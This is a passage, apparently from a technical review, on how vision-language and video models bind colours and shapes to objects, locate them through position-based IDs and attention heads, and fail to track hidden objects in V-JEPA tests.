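| F (red, blue, mug, bowl) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| O (red mug, blue mug, red bowl, blue bowl) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The binding information in a representation Z is the mutual information between Z and the object code,

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z).

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before looking at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. If the two scenes above are equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit. A representation that only lists the features doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so it has no binding information. If a representation always makes one of the scenes 90% likely, and that scene is the correct one 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.47 bits and the binding information is about 0.53 bits.

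In most datasets the features also vary, so a model can gain some information about objects just by recognising colours and shapes. Huang and colleagues therefore also measure I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z), the information about objects that the feature code does not account for.

They estimate H(O | Z) by training probes to predict each entry of the object code in turn, given the true values of the earlier entries. They then add up the prediction losses. An imperfect probe's loss is higher than the true uncertainty, so this method tends to underestimate I(O; Z). The estimate of I(O; Z | F) can be too high or too low, because it also depends on the loss of a feature probe, and a poor feature probe raises the estimate.

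The main test used images of 18 coloured shapes, drawn from 8 colours and 8 shapes, with 39.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects. In DINOv2-Large, the best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from the single token that summarises the image. A linear probe recovered 5.7 bits, almost all of it about the features themselves. A probe that could choose which patches to read recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the full set of patch tokens.

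The patch result is less impressive than it sounds because the shapes never overlap. A patch on a red square may show both its colour and its shape, so the probe can find the pairing by reading the right patch. The definition of binding information doesn't require the encoder to compute anything, either. Huang and colleagues prove that processing can't add binding information, so the image always contains at least as much as any layer. They measure how much survives in a form their probes can read, and they note that the model may not use it.

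Overlap did affect the results in another of their tests, which used rendered scenes of simple solids and combined the summary token with an average of the patch tokens. Binding information beyond the features was 58.7% of the maximum when the camera looked down from high up, and 45.0% when it was low and objects hid more of each other. Singal, by contrast, found no effect of occlusion on same-object answers after matching for object size. These findings are compatible because a model may group the visible patches of a half-hidden mug correctly while its pooled summary does not preserve which colour goes with which shape.

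### How a VLM marks out an object

In a VLM, the language model has to find an object among the patch tokens before it can report where it is. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, asked two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and one of InternVL-3.5 to draw a box around a named object. They kept only objects that all three models recognised in the original photograph and no longer reported after the object had been painted out, so the models could not rely on context alone. Then they altered the image tokens on their way into the language model. The table gives the percentage of boxes that overlapped the correct box sufficiently, averaged over three thresholds:

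| Change to the image tokens | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Object's tokens replaced by an average | 5.9 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| Random tokens replaced (8% for LLaVA, 16% for InternVL) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 70.5 |
| Object's tokens shuffled among themselves | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| All image tokens shuffled | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

Removing the object's tokens ruins localisation, while removing at least as many random tokens hardly affects it. For LLaVA, rearranging the tokens inside the object makes almost no difference, as if any token from a mug, whether from the handle or the rim, marked the position it occupies as part of the mug. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this containerization. When they copied random tokens from inside the object into a ring around it, all three models drew correspondingly larger boxes.

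They conclude that the arrangement inside the object is largely irrelevant, but this fits LLaVA better than InternVL, whose score nearly halved when they shuffled it. Shuffling did not affect how well any of the three models named the object.

To find which layers of the language model use the object's tokens, researchers blocked attention to those tokens from all later tokens, four layers at a time. This hurt performance most in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and the middle to late layers of InternVL. They then ran each model on a photograph with the object painted out and restored attention heads, one at a time, to their values from the original photograph. Only a few heads recovered much of the answer, and the heads that helped name the object were mostly different from those that helped locate it. Yet disabling the heads that mattered most for naming also made the models much worse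 at locating, which suggests that they identify an object first and then work out its extent.

Psychologists propose the reverse order for human vision, in which an object is picked out before it is recognised. The task may explain the difference, because a model asked for "the mug" has to identify which tokens represent a mug. Each image also contained only one object of the named category, so a category code was enough to select the right tokens. With two mugs on the table, the same mechanism might draw a box around either of them, or around both.

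### The objection that transformers cannot bind

Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that ordinary neural networks lack the means to bind information flexibly. Their architecture and weights, both set during training, largely fix how information flows, so the networks can't easily regroup it to suit a new scene. Li and colleagues mention the related objections that ViTs have no feedback loops for refining a grouping over several passes and that purely connectionist networks can't process symbols.

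A transformer's weights are fixed, but it computes attention anew from the tokens of each image, so a patch on one zebra can draw on different places than an identical patch on another. The probing results show that training can turn this into a usable grouping signal, without slots or feedback. That seems enough to refute the claim that networks with fixed weights can't group patches at all. It is a weaker answer to doubts about their flexibility, because the signal fades with distance and doesn't reliably separate objects of the same class. Being able to decode whether two tokens belong to the same object is also far from symbolic processing.

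VLMs make binding errors. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a VLM described scenes less accurately when more of the objects shared features. Since patch tokens can retain most of the pairings, some of these errors may arise later, when the language model processes the tokens. Cui and colleagues found that VLMs represent which object is where in two places, one of which is the language model.

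### Grouping within a single image

All of these experiments used still images, so they test whether patches belong to one object at one moment. To track an object over time, a model would also have to link a patch in one frame to a patch in a later one. Position helps greatly in telling identical mugs apart within an image, but it becomes misleading once the mugs swap places.

The formal definition has the same limit, because Huang and colleagues require every object to have a distinct set of features and suggest using location to distinguish two otherwise identical objects. Under that scheme, a mug that slides from left to right becomes a different object.

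Even the example in which the zebra's address moved with it compares separate images. The encoder processed each image independently and computed nothing that linked the zebra in the second image to the one in the first.

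## Position-based indices that tie features to an object

An encoder's tokens may preserve that red goes with the square and blue with the circle, but a VLM's language model still has to retrieve the right pairing when it answers a question. Several studies find that it does this with a code for the object's position in the image, which leaves out colour and shape. Researchers first found such content-free codes in text-only models.

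### Binding IDs in text

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short passages, for example that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. Their hypothesis is that the model gives each name and its country a shared label, a binding ID, by adding a vector to the activations of both:

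Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) for the name, and

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k) for the country.

Here f represents the particular name or country, and b represents only its pair number, k. To answer the question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same k as Bob.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt took the average difference between the activations of second countries and first countries over many passages. The countries average out, which leaves an estimate of b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this estimate to the activations for France and subtracting it from those for Thailand should exchange the two IDs. In LLaMA-30B, this edit reduced accuracy on the two questions from 0.99 and 1.00 to 0.00 and 0.03. Exchanging the IDs of the names had the same effect. Exchanging both brought accuracy back to 0.97 and 0.99, which would be very surprising if the edits had simply damaged the activations.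 When random vectors were used instead, accuracy never fell below 0.97.

They also edited the model's position codes so that the activations for the two names traded places in the passage. The answers hardly changed, so a binding ID is not just a token's position in the text. Every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and IDs from one task worked in others. However, in one question-answering task, models bound the pair differently.

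In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that, even in text, a content-free index is only part of how models retrieve an entity. Retrieving an entity by its order works well near the beginning and end of a passage but becomes imprecise in the middle. Models compensate by also matching the entity's content or by using a pointer that leads directly to the target.

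### Matching image tokens to words

*Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) tests whether a VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, attaches matching IDs to image tokens and words. One image shows a green sphere and a red cube. According to the accompanying text, the green object contains item P and the red object contains item I. The question is what the sphere contains. To answer, the model has to connect the sphere's image tokens to the letter P through the word "green".

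They exchanged IDs in the same way as Feng and Steinhardt, with average differences estimated from other shapes, colours and letters. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards:

| IDs exchanged | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Image tokens of the objects | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Item letters | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Colour words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Image tokens and item letters | 1.00 | 0.95 |

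Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 1.00 throughout. In another test, Saravanan and colleagues replaced the sphere's tokens with those of a cone from a different image. The model then answered that the cone contained item P, even though the cone's colour no longer matched the text.

These IDs could still encode location. The two objects always appeared in the same two locations, so the average difference between the objects is also the average difference between the locations. Saravanan and colleagues swapped the positions that the language model assigns to the image tokens, and the answers stayed correct. But the language model uses those positions only when it computes attention, so the swap would not change any location information that the vision encoder had already written into the tokens.

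### How a VLM finds the blue circle

Assouel and colleagues found IDs that clearly do depend on place, and worked out how a VLM uses them. Suppose an image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the model has to complete a sentence that begins "This image contains a red square and a". Three groups of attention heads contribute to the answer:

1. At the words "red square", ID retrieval heads match the description to the image tokens and retrieve the object's place, "left".
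2. At the last word of the prompt, ID selection heads compute the place of the object that the sentence hasn't mentioned yet, "right".
3. Feature retrieval heads use "right" as their query, compare it with the keys of the image tokens, and retrieve what those tokens represent, "blue" and "circle".

Assouel and colleagues call the place codes position IDs. As expected, Qwen2-VL's activations at the last word mainly reflect the target's position first, in layers 18 to 21, and then its colour and shape, in layers 23 to 26.

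To find the heads responsible, the researchers used causal mediation analysis, here an interchange intervention on one head at a time. They copied the head's output from a run on an altered picture into the original run, and measured how far this moved the model towards a predicted wrong answer. The measure is

s = [M*(a*) − M*(a)] − [M(a*) − M(a)],

where M(a) is the model's score for the original answer a, a* is the predicted wrong answer, and M* is the model with the copied output. Each group of heads has its own test:

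| Heads | Altered picture | Where the output is copied | Predicted answer | Main layers in Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | Square and circle trade places | "red square" | red | 12–16 |
| ID selection | Square and circle trade places | Last word | red | 18–19 |
| Feature retrieval | The circle is green | Last word | green | 20–27 |

In the first test, the red square is on the right in the altered picture, so a retrieval head outputs "right". Copying this output into the original run should make the model treat the right-hand object as the one already mentioned. The model should then select "left", find the red square there and name it again. In the second test, the copied output is already "left", because the circle is on the left in the altered picture. Seven VLMs from the Qwen and LLaVA families behaved as predicted.

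Assouel and colleagues then edited the IDs. In photorealistic images of two coloured animals, they subtracted the average ID for one side and added the average ID for the other. This made the model name the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time, for all three groups of heads in all seven models. These figures come from the best settings for the edit's strength and the number of heads, so they are probably a little optimistic.

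An earlier version of the study swapped the IDs of two objects within the image tokens of Qwen2-VL-7B. It changed only the tokens' keys, not the values that carry their colour. When the edit covered the layers with feature retrieval heads, the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. Editing earlier layers was far less effective. So the model can answer "blue" when asked about the red square, even though the picture and the colour information in the tokens are unchanged.

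The codes also transfer between tasks. Assouel and colleagues took position IDs from the sentence-completion task and added them while the model answered questions about spatial relations, such as the colour of the object directly above another. Accuracy rose in the five models that had room to improve. This shows that the two tasks share a code, but it doesn't show that the models got better at working out relations, because the added ID indicates where the answer is.

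"Left" might mean a place in the frame or a place among the objects. To distinguish the two, the researchers arranged four objects in a two-by-two block and moved the block around a three-by-three grid. The block always covered the central cell, but the object in that cell could be at any corner of the block. In the Qwen models, position IDs mostly followed the object's place within the block. This tendency was weaker in the LLaVA models.

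### Places attached to words

To tell whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat, a VLM has to connect each animal's location in the image with the word "dog" or "cat". Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found that VLMs attach a code for each object's location, which they call a spatial ID, to the activations of the object's name.

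One experiment ran a VLM on a photograph and its mirror image, then copied some of the activations from the mirrored run into the original run. Copying the image tokens reversed the model's answer about location in early layers, while copying all the text tokens did so in later layers. Copying only the object names had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers, which suggests that the model transfers location information from image to text in those layers.

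To extract the code, Kang and colleagues placed pictures of objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid and computed

Δ(i, j) = average over objects o of [φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)].

Here φ(o, i, j) is the activation of the object's name when the object is in cell (i, j), and φ̄(o) is the average over all cells. Subtracting this average removes the name's meaning and leaves what depends on position. In a test of 11 VLMs on real photographs, changing the ID on the object's name to reverse the model's answer switched the median model's preference between the two answers about 64% of the time. Noise vectors of the same length did this 29.5% of the time, so the size of the edit may account for a good part of the effect, though not all of it.

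When LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-Vision 11B answered wrongly, their spatial IDs also tended to point the wrong way, as if the language model had reasoned correctly from a wrong location. Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with an extra penalty for incorrect spatial IDs. It scored 91% on left-right and similar questions, compared with 85% after equally long training without the penalty.

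Spatial IDs form a flat grid, which makes depth hard to represent. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving an ID up or down the grid changed the model's answers about "in front" and "behind" as well as "above" and "below". A model that confuses depth with height would have difficulty representing a mug behind a box, because the two can occupy the same part of the image and differ only in depth.

### Order information in the background

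These codes could originate in the vision encoder or in the language model. Cui and colleagues tried to distinguish between these possibilities in five VLMs from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. Most of their images show three items in a row or column, with a question about the item on one side of another. They first did an interchange at the last word of the prompt. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the interchange had no effect up to layer 19, transferred the target's position in layers 20 to 22, and transferred its colour from layer 23 onward. Assouel and colleagues found much the same sequence.

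Next, they trained linear probes to predict an item's place in the order from its image tokens at the vision encoder's output. The probes were almost perfect on new images. Their predictions were also consistent on tokens that showed only background. For instance, the probes labeled a whole vertical strip of tokens above and below the leftmost square as "left".

Cui and colleagues tested whether the model uses this background information by replacing tokens in one picture with tokens from another. Suppose the squares in the first picture are red, black and blue from left to right, and the question asks for the colour to the left of the black one. The second picture has blue on the left and red on the right. They put its right-hand tokens on the left of the first picture, and its left-hand tokens on the right. Red stays on the left and blue on the right, but their tokens carry the opposite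 order information. Replacing only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer. Replacing whole strips, including the background, changed it from red to blue, both at the vision encoder's output and in the language model's layers up to about layer 24. A strip contains more tokens than a square, but the extra disruption alone would not make the model choose the opposite colour so consistently.

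The language model can also produce order information itself. To remove the order information that came from the encoder, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square that had been alone in the middle of an image, and the background tokens with those from an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the one-in-three chance level. Under these conditions, swapping only the squares' tokens did reverse the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The researchers conclude that the encoder supplies the main signal and the language model supplies a backup. The backup mostly encodes relative position, while the encoder represents both relative and absolute position.

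If weak order information causes errors, strengthening it should correct some of them. Cui and colleagues tested this on photographs by adding the probes' position directions to every image token. They did not need to tell the model where the objects were or which direction the question was about. The table gives accuracy, with the share of earlier failures that each edit corrected in brackets:

| Edit | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
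|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 60% |
| Random directions | 57% (9.6%) | 65% (13.1%) |
| Position directions | 72% (40.2%) | 82% (54.5%) |

The edit strength in this table varies by example, which inflates the results, but the gains persisted when the researchers chose the strength on separate examples. The edit lowered scores by at most five points on seven benchmarks that don't test spatial relations.

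Edits using directions from a probe for horizontal order corrected 33% of failures on vertical questions, almost as many as edits using directions from a vertical probe (35%). Cui and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared code for order. It could also mean that the edit helps for some more general reason, since you can't tell which object is higher from which one is further left.

This result is in some tension with the earlier ones. Assouel and colleagues redirected answers by editing only the objects' own tokens, but Cui and colleagues found this insufficient unless they first removed the encoder's order information. The two studies used different edits and different questions. One edit changed the keys in the layers that read the tokens, and the other replaced whole tokens. The name of a shape can identify an object directly, while "left of the black square" depends on the layout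 of the row. Running both edits on the same question would show which difference matters.

### Interference between similar objects

Position IDs are less accurate when objects share features. In the earlier version of their study, Assouel and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL-7B a grid of nine objects and asked it to name the one missing from a description. Accuracy was 0.99 when every object had its own colour and shape, and 0.89 when the objects combined only three colours with three shapes. With sixteen objects, accuracy was 0.79 with unique features and 0.59 with shared ones. The model's activations also reflected the objects' positions less clearly in the images with shared features, both at the words that described the other objects and at the last word.

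To test whether the weak IDs caused the errors, the researchers replaced the activation at the last word with an average from easier images in which the target was in the same place. Accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.94 with nine objects and from 0.59 to 0.70 with sixteen, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to shared features. Because the replacement supplies the correct place, the test shows that weak IDs cause some of the errors but doesn't explain why the IDs are weak.

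*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A model can represent a green T by combining a code for "green" with a code for "T", or it can use a separate code for the combination. Under the first scheme, a green T resembles a green L and a red T. The researchers compared the tokens of single letters in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that the pattern of similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected under the first scheme and 0.63 with that expected under the second. When the model searched for a target among many other objects, it attended mostly to objects that shared the target's colour or shape.

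This fits well with the three steps in Assouel and colleagues' account. ID retrieval heads find a place by matching a description, so a blue square could make them less accurate at finding the red one. But the evidence for this part of the explanation is correlational, because the experiments did not vary the overlap between codes while holding everything else fixed.

People reduce this kind of interference by attending to objects one at a time. Some VLMs do something similar in text. Molmo-7B, for instance, writes the coordinates of each object before it gives a count. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that its attention moves from object to object as it writes, and that this attention matches the written coordinates most closely in layer 19. When they replaced one object's attention pattern with another's, the model became more likely to write the other object's coordinates. A group of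 heads in layer 19, which they call search heads, had the largest effect.

The same swaps showed that the model keeps some record of its progress. When the researchers moved its attention to an object later in its usual order, it continued from there and skipped the ones in between. When they moved its attention back to an object it had already counted, it went on to the remaining objects rather than starting again from that point.

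To see what pointing contributes, they fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape first. In the search task, both versions learned to detect a single target almost perfectly. Images with more than one target should have been easier, but only the pointing version still did well on them. It also attended less to the distractors. The direct version had evidently learned some regularity of the training images instead of a way to search.

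Counting gave a similar result, but it is weaker evidence about binding. The models trained on images with at most ten objects, and the direct version scored 0% on images with more. It might have failed simply because no training example had an answer above ten. The pointing version could count past ten by continuing its list.

Models that don't write coordinates also have heads that select a region. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) identified 100 of the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B whose attention follows whichever comic-strip panel the model is describing. Forcing these heads to attend to one of six panels made the model describe that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. The same edit to random heads did not redirect the answer. Editing the identified heads can therefore steer which part of an image the model describes, but the edit targets a region,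 regardless of which object is in it.

### How visual training changes binding in text

Learning to process images also changes how a language model binds words. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on texts that list coloured shapes and then assign an item to each shape. If a text lists "red circle, green triangle" and says that the circle goes with item A, the model has to answer "item A" when asked about red. It learned the task perfectly for up to eight shapes, but averaged only 37.2% on longer lists. Interchange interventions showed that it relied almost entirely on order, for example by linking the second shape to the second item.

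The researchers then trained the model on pictures of the shapes, and afterwards on a mixture of pictures and text. Its accuracy on long text lists rose to 69.5%, although it had never trained on more than eight shapes, and it now retrieved items mainly by matching content. The researchers think the old shortcut stopped working because pictures have no fixed order matching the order of the items. Part of the gain may come from image inputs being longer, since training on text alone, with meaningless tokens inserted between the pairs, raised accuracy to 57.5%.

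Released models show the same tendency. Buzeta and colleagues measured the ratio of each model's reliance on content to its reliance on order. This ratio was higher in the VLM than in its text-only counterpart for Qwen2 (1.50 against 1.38), Qwen2.5 (1.28 against 1.22) and Qwen3 (2.46 against 1.82), though only the Qwen3 difference is large.

Buzeta and colleagues call content matching "symbolic", while Assouel and colleagues use the same word for codes that leave content out. Their findings are compatible, because a VLM can rely less on the order of words in a text and still use an object's place in an image to find its features. The difference between the two meanings matters for tracking because matching an object by its content is closer to using a stored trace or a category code than to using an index.

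### When the object moves

An index in Pylyshyn's sense stays with an object as it moves, but a position ID refers to a place, so it has to change when the object moves. Suppose the red square and the blue circle trade places during a video. The ID "left" picks out the square in the first frame and the circle in the last. To keep referring to the square, the model has to replace "left" with "right".

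With these two objects, the model can do this without tracking anything. Its ID retrieval heads find an object's place from its description, so they can find the red square's new place in the last frame. The model only needs to carry over the description. With two identical red squares, the description matches both, so the model would have to update each position ID from the motion in between. Failing to make these updates would explain VLMs' poor results on shuffled identical cups, although other failures could also explain them.

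Under relative coding, the model would have to update the IDs of stationary objects as well as moving ones. A square that stays still, for example, goes from "left" to "right" when the circle passes from one side of it to the other.

A moving object produces new image tokens in every frame, and the model has to give them the ID that the old ones had. The experiments with exchanged positions don't show that a model can do this, because Feng and Steinhardt, and later Saravanan and colleagues, moved activations that already had an ID.

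None of these studies tests whether a model can do that. Feng and Steinhardt used only text, as did Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Saravanan, Assouel, Cui, Haputhanthri, Gandikota and Bau and their respective colleagues used still images, and Buzeta and colleagues used both.

Only Kang and colleagues included video. They repeated their analysis on models such as LLaVA-Video, using eight-frame clips, and found codes attached to object names that mark when each object appears. Adding the code for a late frame shifted the model towards "after", and adding the code for an early frame shifted it towards "before". These temporal IDs can help to order events, but they don't show whether an early and a late appearance belong to one object or to two similar ones.

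An interchange between two video clips could test the index account directly. An experimenter would take the ID for an object on the left from a clip in which nothing moves, and insert it into a clip where the red square has moved from left to right and the blue circle from right to left. If the model then describes the blue circle, which is now on the left, the ID refers to a place. If it describes the red square, the ID may refer to the object that started on the left. The experimenter would also have to block attention to the earlier frames when the model retrieves the object's features, because a model that looked up "left" in the first frame would find the red square even if the ID only encoded a position.

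## What video models store about an object once it is hidden

In violation-of-expectation tests, psychologists compare how long infants look at a possible event and at a matching impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, but measured the model's prediction error instead of looking time.

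### Surprise at impossible events

V-JEPA receives a few frames of a video, and its predictor infers the tokens of the frames that come next. The encoder then processes the real continuation. The distance between the predicted and the real tokens is the model's "surprise" at time t:

S_t = ‖p(f(V_{t:t+C})) − g(V_{t:t+C+M})‖₁

Here f encodes C context frames, p predicts the tokens of the next M frames, and g computes their actual tokens. The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. Garrido and colleagues averaged S_t over each video and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had the higher average.

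IntPhys is a benchmark of simple rendered scenes in which objects vanish, change shape or jump to a new place. V-JEPA got 98% of the IntPhys pairs right. On two other benchmarks, it scored 66% (GRASP) and 62% (InfLevel-lab). VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two VLMs did little better than untrained networks. On the IntPhys videos about object permanence, smaller V-JEPA models averaged 85.7%, compared with 51.4% for untrained ones.

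Garrido and colleagues concluded that a model can learn intuitive physics just by predicting missing parts of ordinary video in its own representation space. In their view, it therefore needs neither the innate "core knowledge" of objects that some psychologists attribute to infants nor the similar knowledge that some AI researchers have built into their models by hand.

The differences behind these scores are small. For object permanence, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. A gap that small can still be reliable because the two videos in a pair match pixel for pixel apart from the event and its consequences.

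A more serious problem is that half of the impossible events in the IntPhys test videos happen in plain sight, according to *Occlusion resistant learning of intuitive physics from videos* (2020). If a visible ball vanishes, a predictor that only extends its path by a few frames will make a larger error, even if it can't represent a hidden ball. *IntPhys* (2018), which introduced the benchmark, reports that people also made more errors when events were hidden, but not when there were more objects.

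Garrido and colleagues question how well V-JEPA remembers hidden objects. The model did well with as few as two context frames, from which it predicted the next 14. They suggest that if a red ball appeared early in a longer context and was then hidden, the model might fail to predict that the ball would reappear.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, built a harder benchmark in which every test involves occlusion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both benchmarks:

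| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |

People scored 96.4% on IntPhys 2, where chance is 50%. Each model's score is the best of several runs, so it overstates the model's typical performance. Occlusion may not be the only cause of the drop, because IntPhys 2 also has photorealistic scenes, and the camera moves in many of its videos.

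### What else changes the prediction error

A video can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with videos of a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. The sphere then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping over the opening and falling through the platform are impossible, while the other two combinations are normal.

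In both settings, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped than when it fell. If the error measured physical surprise, it should have been higher for stopping in one setting and for falling in the other. Instead, it was lower when the sphere passed through solid material than when it landed normally. Hristov and colleagues also classified individual clips using an error threshold chosen on separate scenes. This method flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every normal landing.

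In other videos of physical interactions, repeating a single frame raised the average error, even though nothing moves in such a clip. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered it. These experiments show that a higher error need not come from a violated expectation about objects, although they don't test memory for hidden objects.

Averaging over the whole video can also hide where the error comes from. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the patches and moments at which each violation becomes visible, then compared the error there with the usual measure, the error over the whole prediction. For a small V-JEPA model trained on video from head cameras worn by young children, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). This model scored below 50% on both measures, so some disagreement is unsurprising. But a similar model trained on other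 child-camera video scored about 80% on one set of continuity tests by the usual measure and only 54% at the marked locations, so much of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the videos.

The possible video sometimes had a higher error than the impossible one at the location of the violation. Xu and Cai suggest that the possible video may contain a moving object there that is missing from the impossible one. Empty floor is easy to predict, even when a ball should be there.

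Xie and Alanwar used filmed magic tricks to test for surprise in V-JEPA 2, comparing the model's prediction error with viewers' ratings of when they were surprised. They could not distinguish the error at those moments from the effect of motion in the video. The model may have no expectation about the hidden coin or card, or prediction error may be a poor way to detect such an expectation. The researchers therefore designed a test of the predictor's output for the hidden region itself.

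### Two worlds that differ only in the hidden region

Xie and Alanwar keep both parts of V-JEPA 2 frozen and ask whether the predictor fills a hidden region as if it contained a ball. The main test has five steps:

1. They render a ball moving along a row for 0.53 seconds, sometimes with other shapes moving elsewhere in the frame. The scene then continues in two ways. In the "present" world the ball keeps moving, and in the "absent" world it vanishes. The two worlds are identical except in the strip along the ball's path.
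2. From the moment the worlds diverge, they withhold the strip from the encoder. It still receives the rest of the frame and the earlier view of the ball.
3. The predictor infers the missing tokens, ẑ.
4. The same encoder processes each complete world. This gives two reference sets of tokens for the strip, z_present and z_absent.
5. For each step of 0.27 seconds, they compare ẑ with both references at the ball's expected position. If ẑ is closer to z_present, the decision is "present".

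The strip has no visible cover, such as a screen, and the test depends on this. If a screen covered the strip in both worlds, the correct prediction would be the screen, and the two references would not show whether the ball was behind it.

To measure how strongly the prediction favours one world, they use a signed distance:

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

Suppose the two worlds are 10 units apart, and the prediction is 8 units from the absent world and 7 from the present one. Then e = (8 − 7)/10 = 0.1, which means the prediction is slightly closer to the present world. If the prediction is equally far from both, e = 0.

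A predictor might favour "present" regardless of what it has been shown. The never-shown control measures this bias by using the same mask without ever showing a ball. In the exit control, a ball leaves the frame just as the mask begins. A model that has only registered that a ball was somewhere in the scene may pass the never-shown control but should fail the exit control.

The table gives the percentage of 60 scenes in which the decision was "present" for ViT-H, the middle of the three sizes of V-JEPA 2 that they tested:

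| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Never-shown control, moving | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 42 | 52 | 35 |
| Never-shown control, stationary | 67 | 23 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first step and the second, the share of "present" decisions for a moving ball falls from 92% to 0%. It falls from 58% to 0% for the smallest model and from 98% to 17% for the largest, so a larger model doesn't solve the problem. From 0.53 seconds onward, ViT-H keeps a stationary ball in 41% of scenes on average. This is well above the control but below the 97% that copying the last visible tokens would give.

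Showing the ball again at the end of the clip barely helped. When the last four frames of the strip were visible and contained the ball, "present" decisions rose only in the step immediately before those frames, from 0% to 15%. The predictor evidently didn't connect the ball's two appearances across the gap.

One model size, ViT-H, kept track of the hidden ball for about a second in most scenes when the mask was more like those used in training. The earlier tests leave most of the frame visible, whereas V-JEPA 2's training hides about 90% of the video, in blocks that cover the same place in every frame. Xie and Alanwar therefore hid a block ahead of the ball in every frame, with the ball visible for 2.1 seconds before it entered the block. ViT-H kept the ball in 52% of scenes after 0.27 seconds and in at most 30% later. When they also hid a random 90% of the rest of the video, apart from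 the ball's approach, ViT-H kept the ball in at least 87% of scenes until 1.07 seconds, and then the figure fell to 27%. The other two model sizes still lost the ball after the first step.

One possible explanation is that the predictor fills a hidden region from whatever is visible beside it at the same moment, and relies on the past only when few such neighbours are visible. Xie and Alanwar treat this as a hypothesis, and some of their training results don't fit it well. Whatever the cause, the early loss occurs when most of the frame is visible, as is normal for a camera, so it is not a fixed limit of ViT-H.

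### Information the predictor does not use

The predictor could keep track of a ball only if the encoder's tokens contained the information needed to do so. In the closed-box tests, the tokens did contain it, since the linear probe described earlier decoded the box's contents with 0.91 to 1.00 accuracy for 3.5 seconds.

To test the predictor, Xie and Alanwar used matching scenes in which the box opens again, and withheld the part of the image that would show what was inside. When the box had moved while closed, the decision was "present" in 5% of scenes after 0.53 seconds, 2% after 1.07 seconds and none after 2 seconds or more. When the box had stayed in place, the decision was "present" in 3% to 17% of scenes.

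This comparison used a trained probe for the encoder but a fixed distance rule for the predictor, which might seem unfair. So the researchers trained a probe on the encoder's representations of the two worlds and applied it to the predictor's output. The probe found the ball in 2% of scenes at 0.53 seconds and in none afterwards.

However, a new probe trained directly on the predictor's output distinguished scenes in which a ball had entered the box from control scenes with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. The predictor's output therefore does depend on whether a ball went into the box, but it lacks the pattern that the encoder produces for a ball at that position.

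The encoder can also lose information about a hidden object. When Xie and Alanwar added a coin to video of a real hand, a probe detected the coin with an accuracy of 0.75 to 0.89 while the hand was open, but only 0.56 to 0.59 once it had closed. The large gap between encoder and predictor was found in simple rendered scenes, whereas in this more realistic case most of the information was gone before it reached the predictor.

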